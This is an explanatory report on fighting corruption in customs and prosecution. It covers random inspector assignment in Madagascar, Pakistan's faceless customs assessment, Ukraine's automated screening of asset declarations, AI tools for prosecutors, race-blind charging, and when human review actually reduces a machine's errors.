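Suspicious pairings of brokers and inspectors fell almost to zero, then returned about four months later. Someone in the IT department had found a way to turn off the automatic message notifying GasyNet of each new declaration. While it was off, GasyNet couldn't assign inspectors to declarations, and a broker who knew when to file could still get the preferred inspector.

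In the year after the handover, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) bypassed GasyNet this way. Many belonged to brokers who happened to file at the wrong moment. But 36% of the 1,275 went to an inspector who was handling too many of that broker's declarations, and brokers tended to get the inspectors they had favoured before.

If those 36% were the corrupt ones, the scheme had shrunk from about 10% of declarations to 2.6%. The estimated loss fell only slightly, from 3% of taxes to 2.6%. The conspirators seem to have reserved the new trick for the most profitable shipments, on which tax would have been 130% higher without it. The contrast with the earlier period is partly misleading, because the earlier 10% must have included some innocent declarations, which lowered the average loss per declaration.

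The handover worked for the declarations that reached GasyNet. Some inspectors and brokers still met more often than expected by chance, but the inspectors showed no sign of favouring those brokers.

### More fraud reports, little more revenue

Customs inspectors may miss fraud because they lack information. Only 38% of Malagasy inspectors said they knew which firms were likely to cheat. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in a randomised trial at eight ports from October 2018, reported in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*

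Each working day, GasyNet picked 24 high-risk declarations at random. Analysts in the customs risk unit wrote detailed comments on most of them. Ideally, these included a likely price, earlier shipments for comparison and instructions such as whether to scan the container. Where inspectors had no other valuation advice, the comments made them 3.1 percentage points more likely to report fraud. Tax rose by 1%.

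For another randomly chosen group of declarations, inspectors saw a message that auditors would review their work. They scanned more containers but found no more fraud and collected no more tax. The message did not threaten any penalty, and the trial ran during a presidential election, when inspectors may have expected new bosses soon.

GasyNet also wrote much fuller valuation reports for about 5% of declarations, at around $250 each. The researchers estimate that these raised the chance of a fraud report by 21.7 percentage points but the tax by only 5.2%, although GasyNet's values were on average more than a third above the declared ones. The comparison was not randomised. GasyNet's values could also be wrong, but probably not by enough to explain such a small correction. Customs judged inspectors partly by how often they reported fraud on these declarations, so an inspector could record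 a small fraud, improve their figures and leave the importer with most of the savings.

Inspectors also responded less when more tax was at stake, whereas an honest inspector with limited time would do the opposite. When an importer declared half of GasyNet's estimated value, inspectors raised the declared value by an average of about 22% if the potential tax was below $10,000, and by about 10% if it was above.

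An invented example shows why. An importer undervalues a shipment and saves $30,000 in duty. If the inspector reports it, the importer owes the duty plus a $10,000 fine, and the inspector receives a tenth of the fine, or $1,000. (Malagasy inspectors get 5% to 20% of the fines they issue.) Any bribe between $1,000 and $40,000 leaves both better off. On a shipment a hundredth of that size, the range is $10 to $400, which is hardly worth the risk.

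Telling the inspector what the goods are worth doesn't change this range. The advice helps if someone later compares it with what the inspector did and punishes the inspector for a bad answer. In a survey before the trial, only 6% of inspectors said that customs punished unethical behaviour. Fear may also explain some of the leniency, since 31% said that businesses regularly threatened them.

### Pakistan's hidden appraisers

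Pakistan has tried to keep importers and officials from meeting. In December 2024 the Federal Board of Revenue (FBR), the tax and customs authority, launched *faceless assessment* in Karachi. According to Dawn's *FBR foils attempt to game faceless assessment system*, declarations go to a central unit instead of to officers whom the importer or their agent can approach. Human appraisers still decide the tariff code, value and duty.

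Someone tried to get around this in less than seven weeks. On February 1, 2025, the Press Information Department's *FBR successfully foils an attempt to game the Faceless Customs Assessment System* (2025) announced that customs had suspended the licences of 45 agents. The authorities had also arrested three people and opened an inquiry into an appraiser who allegedly colluded with the agents. The FBR deserves credit for catching them, but if the allegation is true, the agents found a hidden official without much trouble.

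The FBR's case for the system rests mostly on speed and revenue. ARY News' *Pakistan eyes 12-hour customs clearance as maritime reforms advance* (2026) reports that average clearance time fell from 53 hours to 18, and that revenue per declaration rose from 6.8 million rupees to about 7.7 million. Syed Shakeel Shah, who runs customs at the FBR, called this a 16% increase, but it is 13%:

7.7 ÷ 6.8 − 1 = 13.2%

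Higher prices, higher duty rates or larger shipments could also raise revenue per declaration without any change in honesty. The fall from 53 hours to 18 dates from the creation of a government task force on shipping, which made many other changes, not from the launch of faceless assessment.

Textile mills give a very different account. In October 2026 their association cited an FBR review committee, which had reportedly found that assessments became slower after the launch and importers asked for reviews more often (BolNews' *Textile Industry Urges FBR* quotes the letter). The FBR replied two days later that these figures came mostly from the first months and that things had since improved, according to Ansari (2026), in *fbr faceless customs assessment*. The two sets of figures fit together surprisingly well:

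| | Before launch | After launch | FBR's reply, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 25.6 hours | 40.2 hours | 20.57 hours |
| Cleared within 48 hours | 84% | 70% | 83% |
| Requests for review | 6% | 14% | no new figure |

The association calls the first row assessment time and the FBR calls it clearance time, but both use 40.2 hours, so they probably mean the same thing. If so, the system made assessments much slower at first, but they are now about a fifth faster than under the old one. The share cleared within two days has returned to its starting level. A newer figure for reviews would be more useful than either of these, because a fast assessment can still be wrong. Speed is also weak evidence of integrity, since the suspicious declarations in Toamasina were the ones that cleared quickly.

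### What the Pakistani audits found

The FBR's customs auditors examined 13,140 declarations from the system's first three months, December 16, 2024 to March 15, 2025. The newspaper Dawn reports that they found problems in 2,530 (19%) and estimated the loss at about 100 billion rupees.

That total is doubtful. The auditors found 5 billion rupees of evaded duty and tax, and most of the rest seems to be fines that customs could have imposed. Profit's *Pakistan’s Faceless Customs Assessment System breached, clearing banned goods worth Rs10.5 billion* puts the loss from the same audit at 38 billion. Without a similar audit of the old system, even the 5 billion doesn't show whether faceless assessment made evasion worse.

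One widely reported example also looks wrong. According to the audit, customs cleared a Toyota Land Cruiser worth 10 million rupees at a value of 17,635 rupees. The government replied in the Press Information Department's *Beneficiaries of Old System Malign Faceless Customs System* (2025) that customs had assessed the car at 10.05 million rupees and collected 47.2 million in duty and taxes.

More worryingly, some importers who disliked their assessment asked customs to cancel the declaration, waited a few days or weeks, and filed it again with the same false details. The second assessment came out lower, and they also avoided a fine. If a different appraiser handles each attempt, refiling gives the importer another chance to escape detection. For example, if one appraiser in four would miss the fraud, an importer who can try three times has a 58% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.75³) without bribing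 anyone. Customs could largely prevent this by linking each new declaration to the cancelled one.

The FBR rejected the leaked audits as flawed. According to Dawn, officials alleged that some of the auditors had grievances about promotion, and they opened an inquiry into who leaked the reports. The FBR's objections may be valid, but it is assessing its own reform.

A newer audit doesn't settle the argument. Bilal (2026), in *FBR's Import Blunders Cost Rs. 356 Crore*, reports that auditors found 7,585 consignments with the wrong tariff code and 2,246 with values that were too low, which together cost 3.56 billion rupees. The report came out in July 2026, but Bilal gives no dates for the shipments and doesn't mention faceless assessment. The auditors said the same failures had recurred for several years, so at least some of the problem is older than the new system. Customs had recovered only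 2.5 million rupees, less than a tenth of one percent of the loss, which shows how hard it is to correct a bad assessment later.

### Honest strangers and experienced insiders

When Pakistan's FBR introduced faceless assessment, it abolished the groups of appraisers who specialised in particular kinds of goods. In July 2026 Khurram Ijaz, who advises the national federation of chambers of commerce on customs, called for an independent review of whether abolishing them was a mistake (The AZB's *Faceless Assessment should undergo independent review, says Khurram Ijaz*). He supports faceless assessment but says that machinery, chemicals, medicines and electronics need appraisers who know them, and he points out that India kept specialist groups when it made its assessments faceless.

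The FBR is also moving the central unit from Karachi to Islamabad. In 2025 it said it would staff the new centre mainly with fresh graduates on three-year contracts and send the Karachi appraisers to other departments. By October 2026 it had hired 280 people to assess goods and scheduled their training for that month and the next, according to UA.News' *Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif orders scanners installed at airports*.

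There is a good case for replacing experienced inspectors with people who don't know the traders. In Toamasina, the time an inspector had spent at the port was by far the best predictor of involvement in suspicious pairings. But in a survey of 20 inspectors, those with more of these pairings were also much more likely to say that they knew which firms cheated. Years at a port teach inspectors what a false declaration looks like and also introduce them to the people who file them. Pakistan is getting rid of inspectors' knowledge along with their relationships with traders.

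Keeping specialists but assigning cases at random within each group, as Ijaz's proposal would allow, preserves more of their knowledge, but small groups are easier to corrupt. If two appraisers out of 40 take bribes, a shipment assigned at random across the whole unit has a 5% chance of going to one of them. If both work in a chemicals group of five, a chemicals shipment has a 40% chance. Pakistan could reduce this risk by having an appraiser from another group check a random sample of each group's work.

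### Where the bribes go

Random assignment can stop brokers from choosing their inspectors, and it nearly did so for four months in Toamasina. Hiding appraisers should also make it harder for them to demand small payments across a counter, though nobody has measured this in Pakistan.

Other corruption moves to whoever controls the new system. In Madagascar, power shifted to someone in IT who could turn off a message. This is worse in one respect, because one administrator can sell access to every inspector in the port.

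Most corruption that happens after a case is assigned remains. A randomly chosen inspector can still take a bribe, and in Senegal inspectors still ran the audits that an algorithm had picked. In Pakistan, officers in Karachi will still examine the cargo in person. If one takes a bribe to describe washing machines as spare parts, an honest appraiser in Islamabad will calculate the wrong duty.

Splitting a case between officials makes a bribe more expensive. Pakistan plans to do this for tax audits, where software will select the taxpayer and separate officers will conduct the audit, make the assessment and review the work (BolNews' *FBR Opens Faceless Tax Audit Center in Islamabad*). A taxpayer might then have to bribe three people they can't identify. They would have a strong reason to bribe an administrator who can see all three names.

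### Pay, rotation, training and logs

Salaries and bonuses can't match bribes on this scale. Inspectors in Madagascar earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per person, and the best performer in Toamasina could win a bonus of $1,000 a quarter. A very senior civil servant told researchers that some inspectors received more than $200,000 a year in informal payments. A good salary still helps by giving an inspector something to lose, provided that customs punishes corruption.

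Rotation made that threat more credible. From October 2016, the 15 inspectors in Toamasina worked under contracts with performance targets. Customs could move them to less desirable posts, and it transferred six. The World Bank reports that inspectors then became less likely to hold cargo until someone paid them. It also credits the reforms with doubling customs revenue in four years, but that overstates their effect. The four years began in 2014, more than a third of the increase came before the contracts, and revenue rose only from 4.9% to 5.7% of national income by 2017. Rotating inspectors also does little to stop a scheme run from the IT department, and after a new president took office in 2019, customs weakened the contracts and kept key IT staff in place.

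Training helps only officials who want to find fraud, and it may not help them quickly. It did little for Dakar's property officials, and a two-month course is unlikely to replace the expertise of Karachi's specialists. Specific information could make up for some of the lost experience. In the Malagasy trial, only comments with figures such as prices, or with references to earlier shipments, improved results. The FBR could keep some of the specialists on to write similar notes for the new appraisers replacing them.

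Logs let someone check all of this afterwards. The system in Toamasina didn't record which inspectors were logged in when a declaration arrived, so the researchers couldn't test individual assignments and had to look for patterns over six months. Finding the declarations that bypassed GasyNet was much easier, because GasyNet could compare its own list with the list of goods that customs had cleared. An IT department that alters its own records can't alter a copy held by someone else. The second scheme still ran for about eight months before it was discovered, even though the comparison only required someone to read two lists every day.

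## How prosecutors use AI to find corruption, sort evidence and weigh charges

An official who takes bribes usually ends up owning more than their salary could have paid for. Many countries therefore require officials to declare their income and property, and anti-corruption agencies use software to search the declarations for this mismatch. Prosecutors, who receive the most serious of these cases, also use AI to sort evidence. A few have tried using it for the *charging decision*, the choice of whether to accuse someone and of which offence.

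### Matching declarations to registers

Ukrainian officials filed more than 634,000 declarations in the first three months of 2026. Software at the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) compares each one with state registers and gives it a risk rating, according to NACP's *Cash in 90 currencies of the world, real estate abroad* (2026). Staff then carry out a "full verification" of the declarations with the highest ratings.

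Suppose an official declares a salary of 600,000 hryvnias, no savings and no property, but the land register lists a flat that her husband bought that year for 4 million. The declaration conflicts with the register, and the flat cost 3.4 million more than her declared income. But his parents may have paid for it, or it may belong to someone else with the same name. The flag is a reason to investigate, and the NACP stresses that opening a full verification doesn't imply an offence.

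The software also misses a lot. It can't detect property that an official uses if the registers don't record the rights to it, so the agency separately monitors how some officials live.

Similar methods work on public contracts. Software can look for rival bidders that share an owner or a telephone number, prices far above the usual level, and tender conditions that only one company could meet. Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence Proposed for Use in Checking Public Procurement and Officials' Declarations* describes a petition asking Ukraine's government to flag such warning signs before it awards contracts. They can have innocent explanations. For example, a hospital that needs a generator during a blackout will pay more than one that orders it in spring. Samuel De Jaegere of the International Anti-Corruption Academy told the Slovenian newspaper Delo that such tools can narrow the range of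 cases to examine but can't replace human judgement.

### From a flag to a conviction

Ukraine publishes unusually detailed results. These figures come from NACP's *Full verification of declarations* (2026):

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Full verifications completed, January to July 2026 | 489 |
| Findings of false data, unexplained assets or similar | 297 |
| Cases sent to other authorities | 262 |
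| Cases that became part of a criminal investigation | 148 |
| Final guilty verdicts, 2024 to 2026 | 17 |

The agency also states that it found violations in 486 of the 489 declarations. That would be 99%, but its stated success rate is 61% and its breakdown adds up to 297 findings. The 486 figure is probably the number of verifications with approved results, since 297 is 61% of 486.

Even the 61% rate is hard to interpret, because it measures how often the agency's staff thought they had found something, and the agency gives no rate for randomly chosen declarations to compare it with. The rate also varies by region, from 85% in Dnipropetrovsk to 39% in the city of Kyiv, which could reflect differences among the officials or among the people checking them.

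The 17 verdicts understate the eventual result because courts are slow and another 68 indictments for false declarations were waiting for a decision. But five people escaped liability because the time limit had expired, and penalties can be small. One court fined a local councillor 17,000 hryvnias for a declaration that was wrong by more than 2 million.

### Declarations that nobody reads

The software also helps decide which declarations staff won't examine. Those with low risk ratings can pass an automated check with no human involved, and 40.3% of eligible declarations for 2025 did so.

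The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) exempts declarations that pass its automated check from full verification. Transparency International Ukraine objects that this let Herman Halushchenko, who served as energy minister and justice minister, avoid a manual check after his declarations for 2021 and 2024 passed. His position would normally have put him near the front of the queue for full verification. According to the group, the exemption applies even if the risk software rated a declaration as high-risk. The NACP disputes the group's account and says automated and full verification are different instruments. Staff are now due to check his declarations by hand.

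This shows that a pass has more effect than a flag, because a flag leads to an investigation that can correct it, while a pass can end scrutiny. It does not show that the declarations were false.

The agency has a good reason to automate. Transparency International Ukraine quotes an OECD estimate of about half a million high-risk declarations in December 2024. According to NACP (2026), staff completed 970 full verifications in 2025. At that rate, they would need more than 500 years to verify them all. Staff could still check every minister's declaration by hand. They could also check a random sample of the declarations the software passed, to show how much it misses.

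### Watching the prosecutors

A prosecutor can take a bribe to dismiss a case, just as a customs inspector can take one to accept a low valuation. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes two systems that monitor prosecutors, but both measure performance rather than corruption. One, in Jiangsu province, tracks how many cases each prosecutor handles and how well, and uses the results for promotions and rewards. The other, in Guizhou, monitors the quality of prosecutors' work. The paper reports no results for either system.

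The method that exposed the customs scheme in Toamasina could be used on prosecutors by comparing how often each one drops cases for each defence lawyer. The results would be much less conclusive, because prosecutors often specialise, whereas customs was supposed to assign declarations almost at random. A good defence lawyer also wins more dismissals without any corruption.

### Four million documents

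In England and Wales, the prosecution must give the defence any material that could reasonably weaken its case or help the accused. The guidance on managing this evidence dates from 1996. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case now contains over 4 million documents, and police must summarise every file that could be relevant. At one minute per document, one officer working 2,000 hours a year would need 33 years just to read them.

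In July 2026, the government accepted recommendations to change the law so that police can use AI to review this material. Officers would use software to find and sort files. A national police AI centre will test tools that write the summaries, with the aim of extending them to all forces in 2027.

The main danger is that the software misses a document that helps the defence. Suppose 200 of the 4 million documents do, and the software finds 95% of them (a share called *recall*). It still misses ten, and one might be the email in which a manager approved the payment that the accused supposedly hid. Checking a document flagged by mistake takes a few minutes, but an innocent person can spend years in prison because of a missed one. The defence can't easily complain about the omission because it doesn't know the document exists. In Britain's Post Office cases, courts convicted innocent branch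 managers after prosecutors failed to disclose known problems with the accounting software.

Spot checks are a poor way to find a handful of useful documents that the software missed. If it wrongly set aside ten among nearly 4 million, an officer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 2.5% chance of finding even one. A sample of that size would reveal a problem if the software had missed thousands of useful documents, but probably not if it had missed ten. Letting the defence propose searches would probably help more, since the defence knows its own case.

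Officers also miss documents, especially after reading thousands, so the software doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. The Home Office announcement gives no recall figure for officers or the software.

### What checking the results can catch

KSL (2026) reports that the Salt Lake County District Attorney's Office in the United States uses AI to make searchable transcripts of police body-camera footage. If five officers attend a 45-minute incident, their cameras record nearly four hours of video. The software flags moments that may matter, and attorneys watch those themselves.

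Prosecutors in Montgomery County, Texas, used AI to search the Snapchat messages of a man convicted of sexually abusing children. It flagged conversations in which the other person appeared to identify as a child. The prosecutors checked the flagged messages against the original records before showing them to the sentencing judge.

Checking each result is good practice, but it catches only false positives, not messages the tool missed. A missed message matters less when prosecutors are looking for proof of guilt, because it weakens only their own case. It harms the accused if prosecutors are looking for evidence that helps the defence.

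In FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asks whether the defence can also search a large body of evidence for material that suits its case if prosecutors can. Giving the defence the files without a comparable search tool may satisfy the disclosure rules but still leave it unable to find what it needs.

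The US Justice Department's 2025 inventory lists 315 uses of AI, according to FedScoop. The department rates 114 of them as high-impact, meaning they could significantly affect people's rights or safety. These totals are a poor guide to AI use in prosecution, because they include prison risk scores and facial recognition. The department's Civil Division, which doesn't handle ordinary criminal cases, accounts for 17 uses, including a plan to summarise depositions and expert reports. The office that supports federal prosecutors lists one, a Palantir tool for analysing case information.

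Romania's organised-crime prosecutors want AI to triage seized digital data and find links between cases. At a meeting in November 2026, officials agreed that people must be able to verify the results and that the tools must only play a supporting role, according to *DIICOT pregătește folosirea inteligenței artificiale în anchete* (2026) ("DIICOT prepares to use artificial intelligence in investigations").

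Prosecutors can fail to do even basic checks of AI output. In Nevada County, California, prosecutors used generative AI to write or proofread court documents and filed false statements in four cases over two months in 2025. One case concerned a petition to release a man from jail. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that an appeals court has appointed a judge to consider sanctions against the district attorney. Madison Maxwell, the former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, said in a sworn declaration that her supervisor urged staff to use AI but that the office had no policy or training. She also said she can't be certain which errors came from her drafting. The office could have identified them if it had saved the AI's output separately from the attorney's edits.

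### The system that picked charges in Shanghai

In December 2021, Chinese researchers announced an "AI prosecutor" that could choose charges on its own. The Pudong district prosecution office in Shanghai built and tested it. The Korea Times' *'More than 97% accuracy': Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor'* (2021) reports that the researchers trained it on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. The program extracted 1,000 features from a written description of a case, most of them too small or abstract to mean anything to a person. It then picked one of eight common offences, including theft, fraud, dangerous driving and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that the authorities often use against dissent.

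Science and Technology Daily (2022), a Chinese newspaper, wrote that the system could judge guilt with more than 97% accuracy. That is a much bigger claim than the researchers' own, which was about filing charges, because a charge does not establish guilt.

The 97% figure most likely measures how often the program chose the same charge as human prosecutors. If so, a program that learned to charge peaceful critics with picking quarrels would be counted as accurate whenever prosecutors had done the same. The Pudong program could be trained and checked only against the decisions of the office it was meant to help. The property formula in Dakar, by contrast, was based on independent assessors' values, which researchers could compare with actual rents.

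The task may also have been easier than it sounds. People wrote the case descriptions, and someone who already thinks a case is theft will tend to describe a theft. If all 17,000 cases ended in a charge, the data also left out those that prosecutors dropped. The program could then learn which offence to choose but not whether to charge anyone, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

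Shi Yong, who led the project, said the system could replace prosecutors "to a certain extent". Other Chinese projects have aimed to assist prosecutors instead. Guo and Yang report that the Jiangsu system drafts indictments and sentencing recommendations. A tender on Shanghai Government Procurement is for a 2026 upgrade to the language model that the city's prosecutors use, as part of a national plan for tools that assist with cases.

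### Why a charge is hard to score

Sim Gill, the district attorney in Salt Lake County, told KSL that his office won't delegate charging decisions to AI. Prosecutors there consider whether the evidence supports each element of the offence and whether a prosecution would serve the interests of justice. Software is more likely to judge the first question well than the second.

Prosecutors who judge whether the evidence is strong enough are partly predicting what a court will do, and court outcomes later provide an incomplete check on that prediction. Nobody learns what would have happened in the cases that prosecutors dropped, and a defendant may plead guilty for fear of a longer sentence rather than because the evidence was strong. The file can also change after the decision, for example if a witness withdraws.

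Nobody can look up later whether a prosecutor's decision served the interests of justice, in the way an auditor can look up whether tax was owed. Mike Holley, the district attorney in Montgomery County, compares a teenager who steals a tie for a job interview with someone who steals one for the thrill of it. The offence may be the same, but he thinks the right outcome could be very different. A current language model could read about the interview in the file and recommend leniency, but tests can only show whether the model agrees with particular people, and somebody has to choose those people.

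When Chinese prosecutors and courts decide whom to detain before trial, the law requires them to consider whether a suspect poses a "social danger" and lists five risks. Guo and Yang describe three systems that turn this assessment into a score. One in Yuncheng uses 60 factors, one in Guangzhou uses 43, and one in Shanghai uses 32. All three apply the same national law, so the designers must have made many of the choices that the law left to officials.

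A prosecutor must also be able to give reasons for a decision. The Pudong program used a thousand features, which couldn't be turned into reasons that a suspect or victim would understand. Newer language models write fluent reasons, but the Nevada County filings suggest that a prosecutor may sign a draft without weighing the case. An anonymous prosecutor in Guangzhou asked whether the prosecutor, the machine or the designer would take responsibility if the Pudong program made a mistake. He also doubted that a program trained on old cases could anticipate how the public would react to a new one.

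### Prosecutors disagree with each other

Defenders of scoring can reply that human prosecutors don't exercise this judgement very consistently. Researchers gave 542 American prosecutors the same written case and asked what they would do, according to WitnessLA. The suspect held a knife, but not in a threatening way. Some prosecutors dismissed the case and others demanded months or years in custody, as Wright, Baughman and Robertson found in *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion*. Many prosecutors also had no meaningful guidelines or supervision. Baughman and Lillquist (2024) call most of the variation "inexplicable".

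Inquest, which published the researchers' account, reports that they emailed 4,484 prosecutors, so only about 12% took part. Prosecutors may also behave differently when a real victim is waiting for an answer. But a gap between dismissal and years in custody is too large to disregard for these reasons, and it means that a suspect's future can depend on which prosecutor handles the case.

Prosecutors may also use individual judgement less often than they suggest. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) argues that it is a myth that prosecutors decide each case on its own facts, free of ideology and general policy, and that this myth helps conventional prosecutors defend their legitimacy. If an office already follows a general rule, such as never charging first-time shoplifters, software could apply it more consistently than the office's attorneys would.

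These findings weaken the case for leaving decisions to prosecutors alone, but they give little support for using a program trained on prosecutors' past decisions. If it were trained on their decisions in the knife case, it would learn the most common answer and repeat it for every suspect, however harsh or lax. The disagreement also makes the 97% from Pudong less impressive. If Chinese prosecutors vary anything like as much as American ones, no program could match them that often on whether to prosecute and how severely, so the Pudong program must have been tested on an easier question, such as which offence a description fits.

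Software could instead show prosecutors how colleagues handled similar cases and prompt them for a reason when the proposed charge is unusual. Offices without guidelines could also write some, which requires no AI.

### Hiding race from the prosecutor

California uses AI to hide certain details in police reports from prosecutors, rather than to choose the charge. A 2022 law, in effect since 2025, requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Most offices use software to remove this information.

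In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) tested a procedure for hiding race in case reports at a large district attorney's office. Software replaced "Black male" with "[race] male" and each name with a label such as "[Victim 1]". It also hid hair colour, eye colour and neighbourhoods. A prosecutor recorded a first charging decision from the redacted report. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photos and video, and made the final decision. Anyone who changed their mind had to explain why in writing.

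Prosecutors charged 57% of the suspects whose cases went through redacted review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no significant effect. With only about 400 redacted reviews, the result was compatible with a sizeable increase or decrease in charging. The office also seems to have had little racial bias to remove, since six years of earlier decisions showed no significant difference in charging rates between otherwise similar suspects of different races.

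Prosecutors changed their first decision in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%, and about two-thirds of the changes were from charging to dismissing. The full file evidently contains a lot that the report doesn't. The file also usually reveals the suspect's race, so the written explanation is the only safeguard at that stage.

The software has improved. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) report in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that prosecutors used bc2, the researchers' newer program, on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In the researchers' tests on police reports from across the United States, the latest version removed everything the law requires from 96.7% of narratives. It left at least one clue that it was meant to remove in 6.7% of narratives, compared with 30% for an earlier version.

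Even a perfectly redacted report can reveal a suspect's race. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate the remaining clues, then used the ratings to predict which of two suspects from the same county was not white, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Information available | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82.1% |
| What remains after the redaction the law requires | 70.2% |
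| What remains after bc2's fuller redaction | 62.7% |
| Only the alleged offences and other basic facts | 52.9% |

Prosecutors have to see the basic facts, so 52.9% is the practical minimum. The law's version is 17.3 points above that, and bc2 removes 7.5 of those points, or 43%, mainly by hiding locations. The figures assume that the software never misses a word, and an experienced prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model. Even so, they are a good reason to add locations to the details the law hides.

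None of this shows whether hiding race changes who gets charged. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) describes a planned randomised trial, with about 49,000 cases at five sites, to test that and whether prosecutors become harsher when they can't see a suspect's name. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they gave no results.

Earlier research suggests the effect could be small in many places. Wright, Cain and Baughman (2025) note in *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions* that a defendant's race and class did not affect charging in their previous experiment. However, Sloan (2019) used real cases and found that defendants accused of property crimes were 5 percentage points more likely to be found guilty if the prosecutor was of a different race.

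Race-blind review also covers only the first charging decision. Yolo County was one of the first to adopt it, according to *Race Blind Charging* (2022) by the county's District Attorney's Office. In July 2026, a judge there found that prosecutors had sought "special circumstances", which can lead to life without parole or the death penalty, more often against Black murder defendants than against comparable defendants of other races. From 2012 to 2024, prosecutors sought them against 6 of 13 Black defendants, 14 of 30 Hispanic defendants and 5 of 19 white defendants, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026).

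These numbers are small, and the Black and Hispanic rates are almost identical, so the raw gap is mainly between white defendants and everyone else. The expert witnesses disagreed about how strong the evidence was. The ruling isn't a finding about the software either, because most of the period came before the county adopted it and the elected district attorney makes the final decision on special circumstances. Davis Vanguard's *After Historic Racial Justice Act Ruling, Yolo DA Dismisses, Refiles Murder Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors responded by dropping and refiling the case, with what the defence says are the same allegations.

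## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's errors

Nevada County's prosecutors could have read their AI-assisted court documents before filing them, but the filings still contained false statements. The IRS and Ghana's revenue authority both cite the same kind of human review when they defend their software.

A reviewer sees the machine's output, forms a view of the case, and then accepts or overrides the output. An override can correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

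### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 10% of them wrong. The reviewer faces 100 wrong results and 900 right ones without knowing which are which. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

share of wrong results corrected × 100 > share of right results spoiled × 900

So the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one.

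| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Corrects 20%, spoils 1% | 20 | 9 | 89 |
| Corrects 50%, spoils 2% | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Corrects 50%, spoils 10% | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Corrects 80%, spoils 10% | 80 | 90 | 110 |

The last reviewer catches four errors in five and still leaves more errors than the machine made alone.

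The more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce errors. If the machine is wrong in 30% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. If it is wrong in 2%, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils a tenth of the right results helps only when the machine is wrong in more than one case in six. An agency that upgrades its model should therefore check whether its old review procedure still reduces errors.

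Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a reviewer clears 40 families whom the machine wrongly flagged for benefit fraud, but also clears 60 real fraudsters. The review adds 20 errors overall, but it still reduces the total harm if stopping an honest family's payments does more than one and a half times as much harm as missing a fraud.

Reviewing all 1,000 cases, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour, costs $10,000. The reviewer who corrects 50% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct decisions removes a net 32 errors, at about $310 each. The agency could instead send this reviewer only the 200 cases about which the machine is least certain. If those contain 60 of the 100 errors, the reviewer corrects 30 and spoils about three correct decisions. The review then costs $2,000, or about $74 per net error removed. But this works only if the machine's errors are concentrated in its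 uncertain cases, and the other 40 errors go unreviewed.

Cutting review to one minute per case would also save money. If the reviewer then accepts everything, though, the remaining $1,000 buys nothing.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The best-known danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. A customs inspector might clear a suspicious container because the software raised no alert, or accept a wrong tariff code despite a document that contradicts it. Green cites police in London who judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

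Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both problems with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first had about 500 members of the public solve sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire for the sums or whom to lend to, earning more if they chose well. Some professionals decided alone, while others got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these professionals which kind of model they had.

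| Who chose | Average repaid on a loan of 100 | Average number of sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals advised by the biased model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals advised by the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The biased model alone | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| The fair model alone | 114.9 | 61.2 |

On their own, the professionals chose no better than chance, and advice didn't improve their choices. Even when a model's advice strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the biased one.

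The professionals mostly ignored the advice, but its bias still affected their choices. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. The biased model made them less likely to choose Italians, and among male participants it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. With the fair model, participants no longer favoured either gender, but Germans still preferred other Germans.

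The models' advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, acknowledges that the researchers did not evaluate the models on a separate set of people. The professionals also had only six facts about each applicant, all of which the biased model used too. A tax auditor with a firm's accounts has a better chance of noticing something the software missed.

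The conference paper also discusses earlier research in which people selectively followed AI when it supported what they already believed. A tax official who distrusts market traders, for example, might accept every flag on a trader but question flags on accountants. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, however, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

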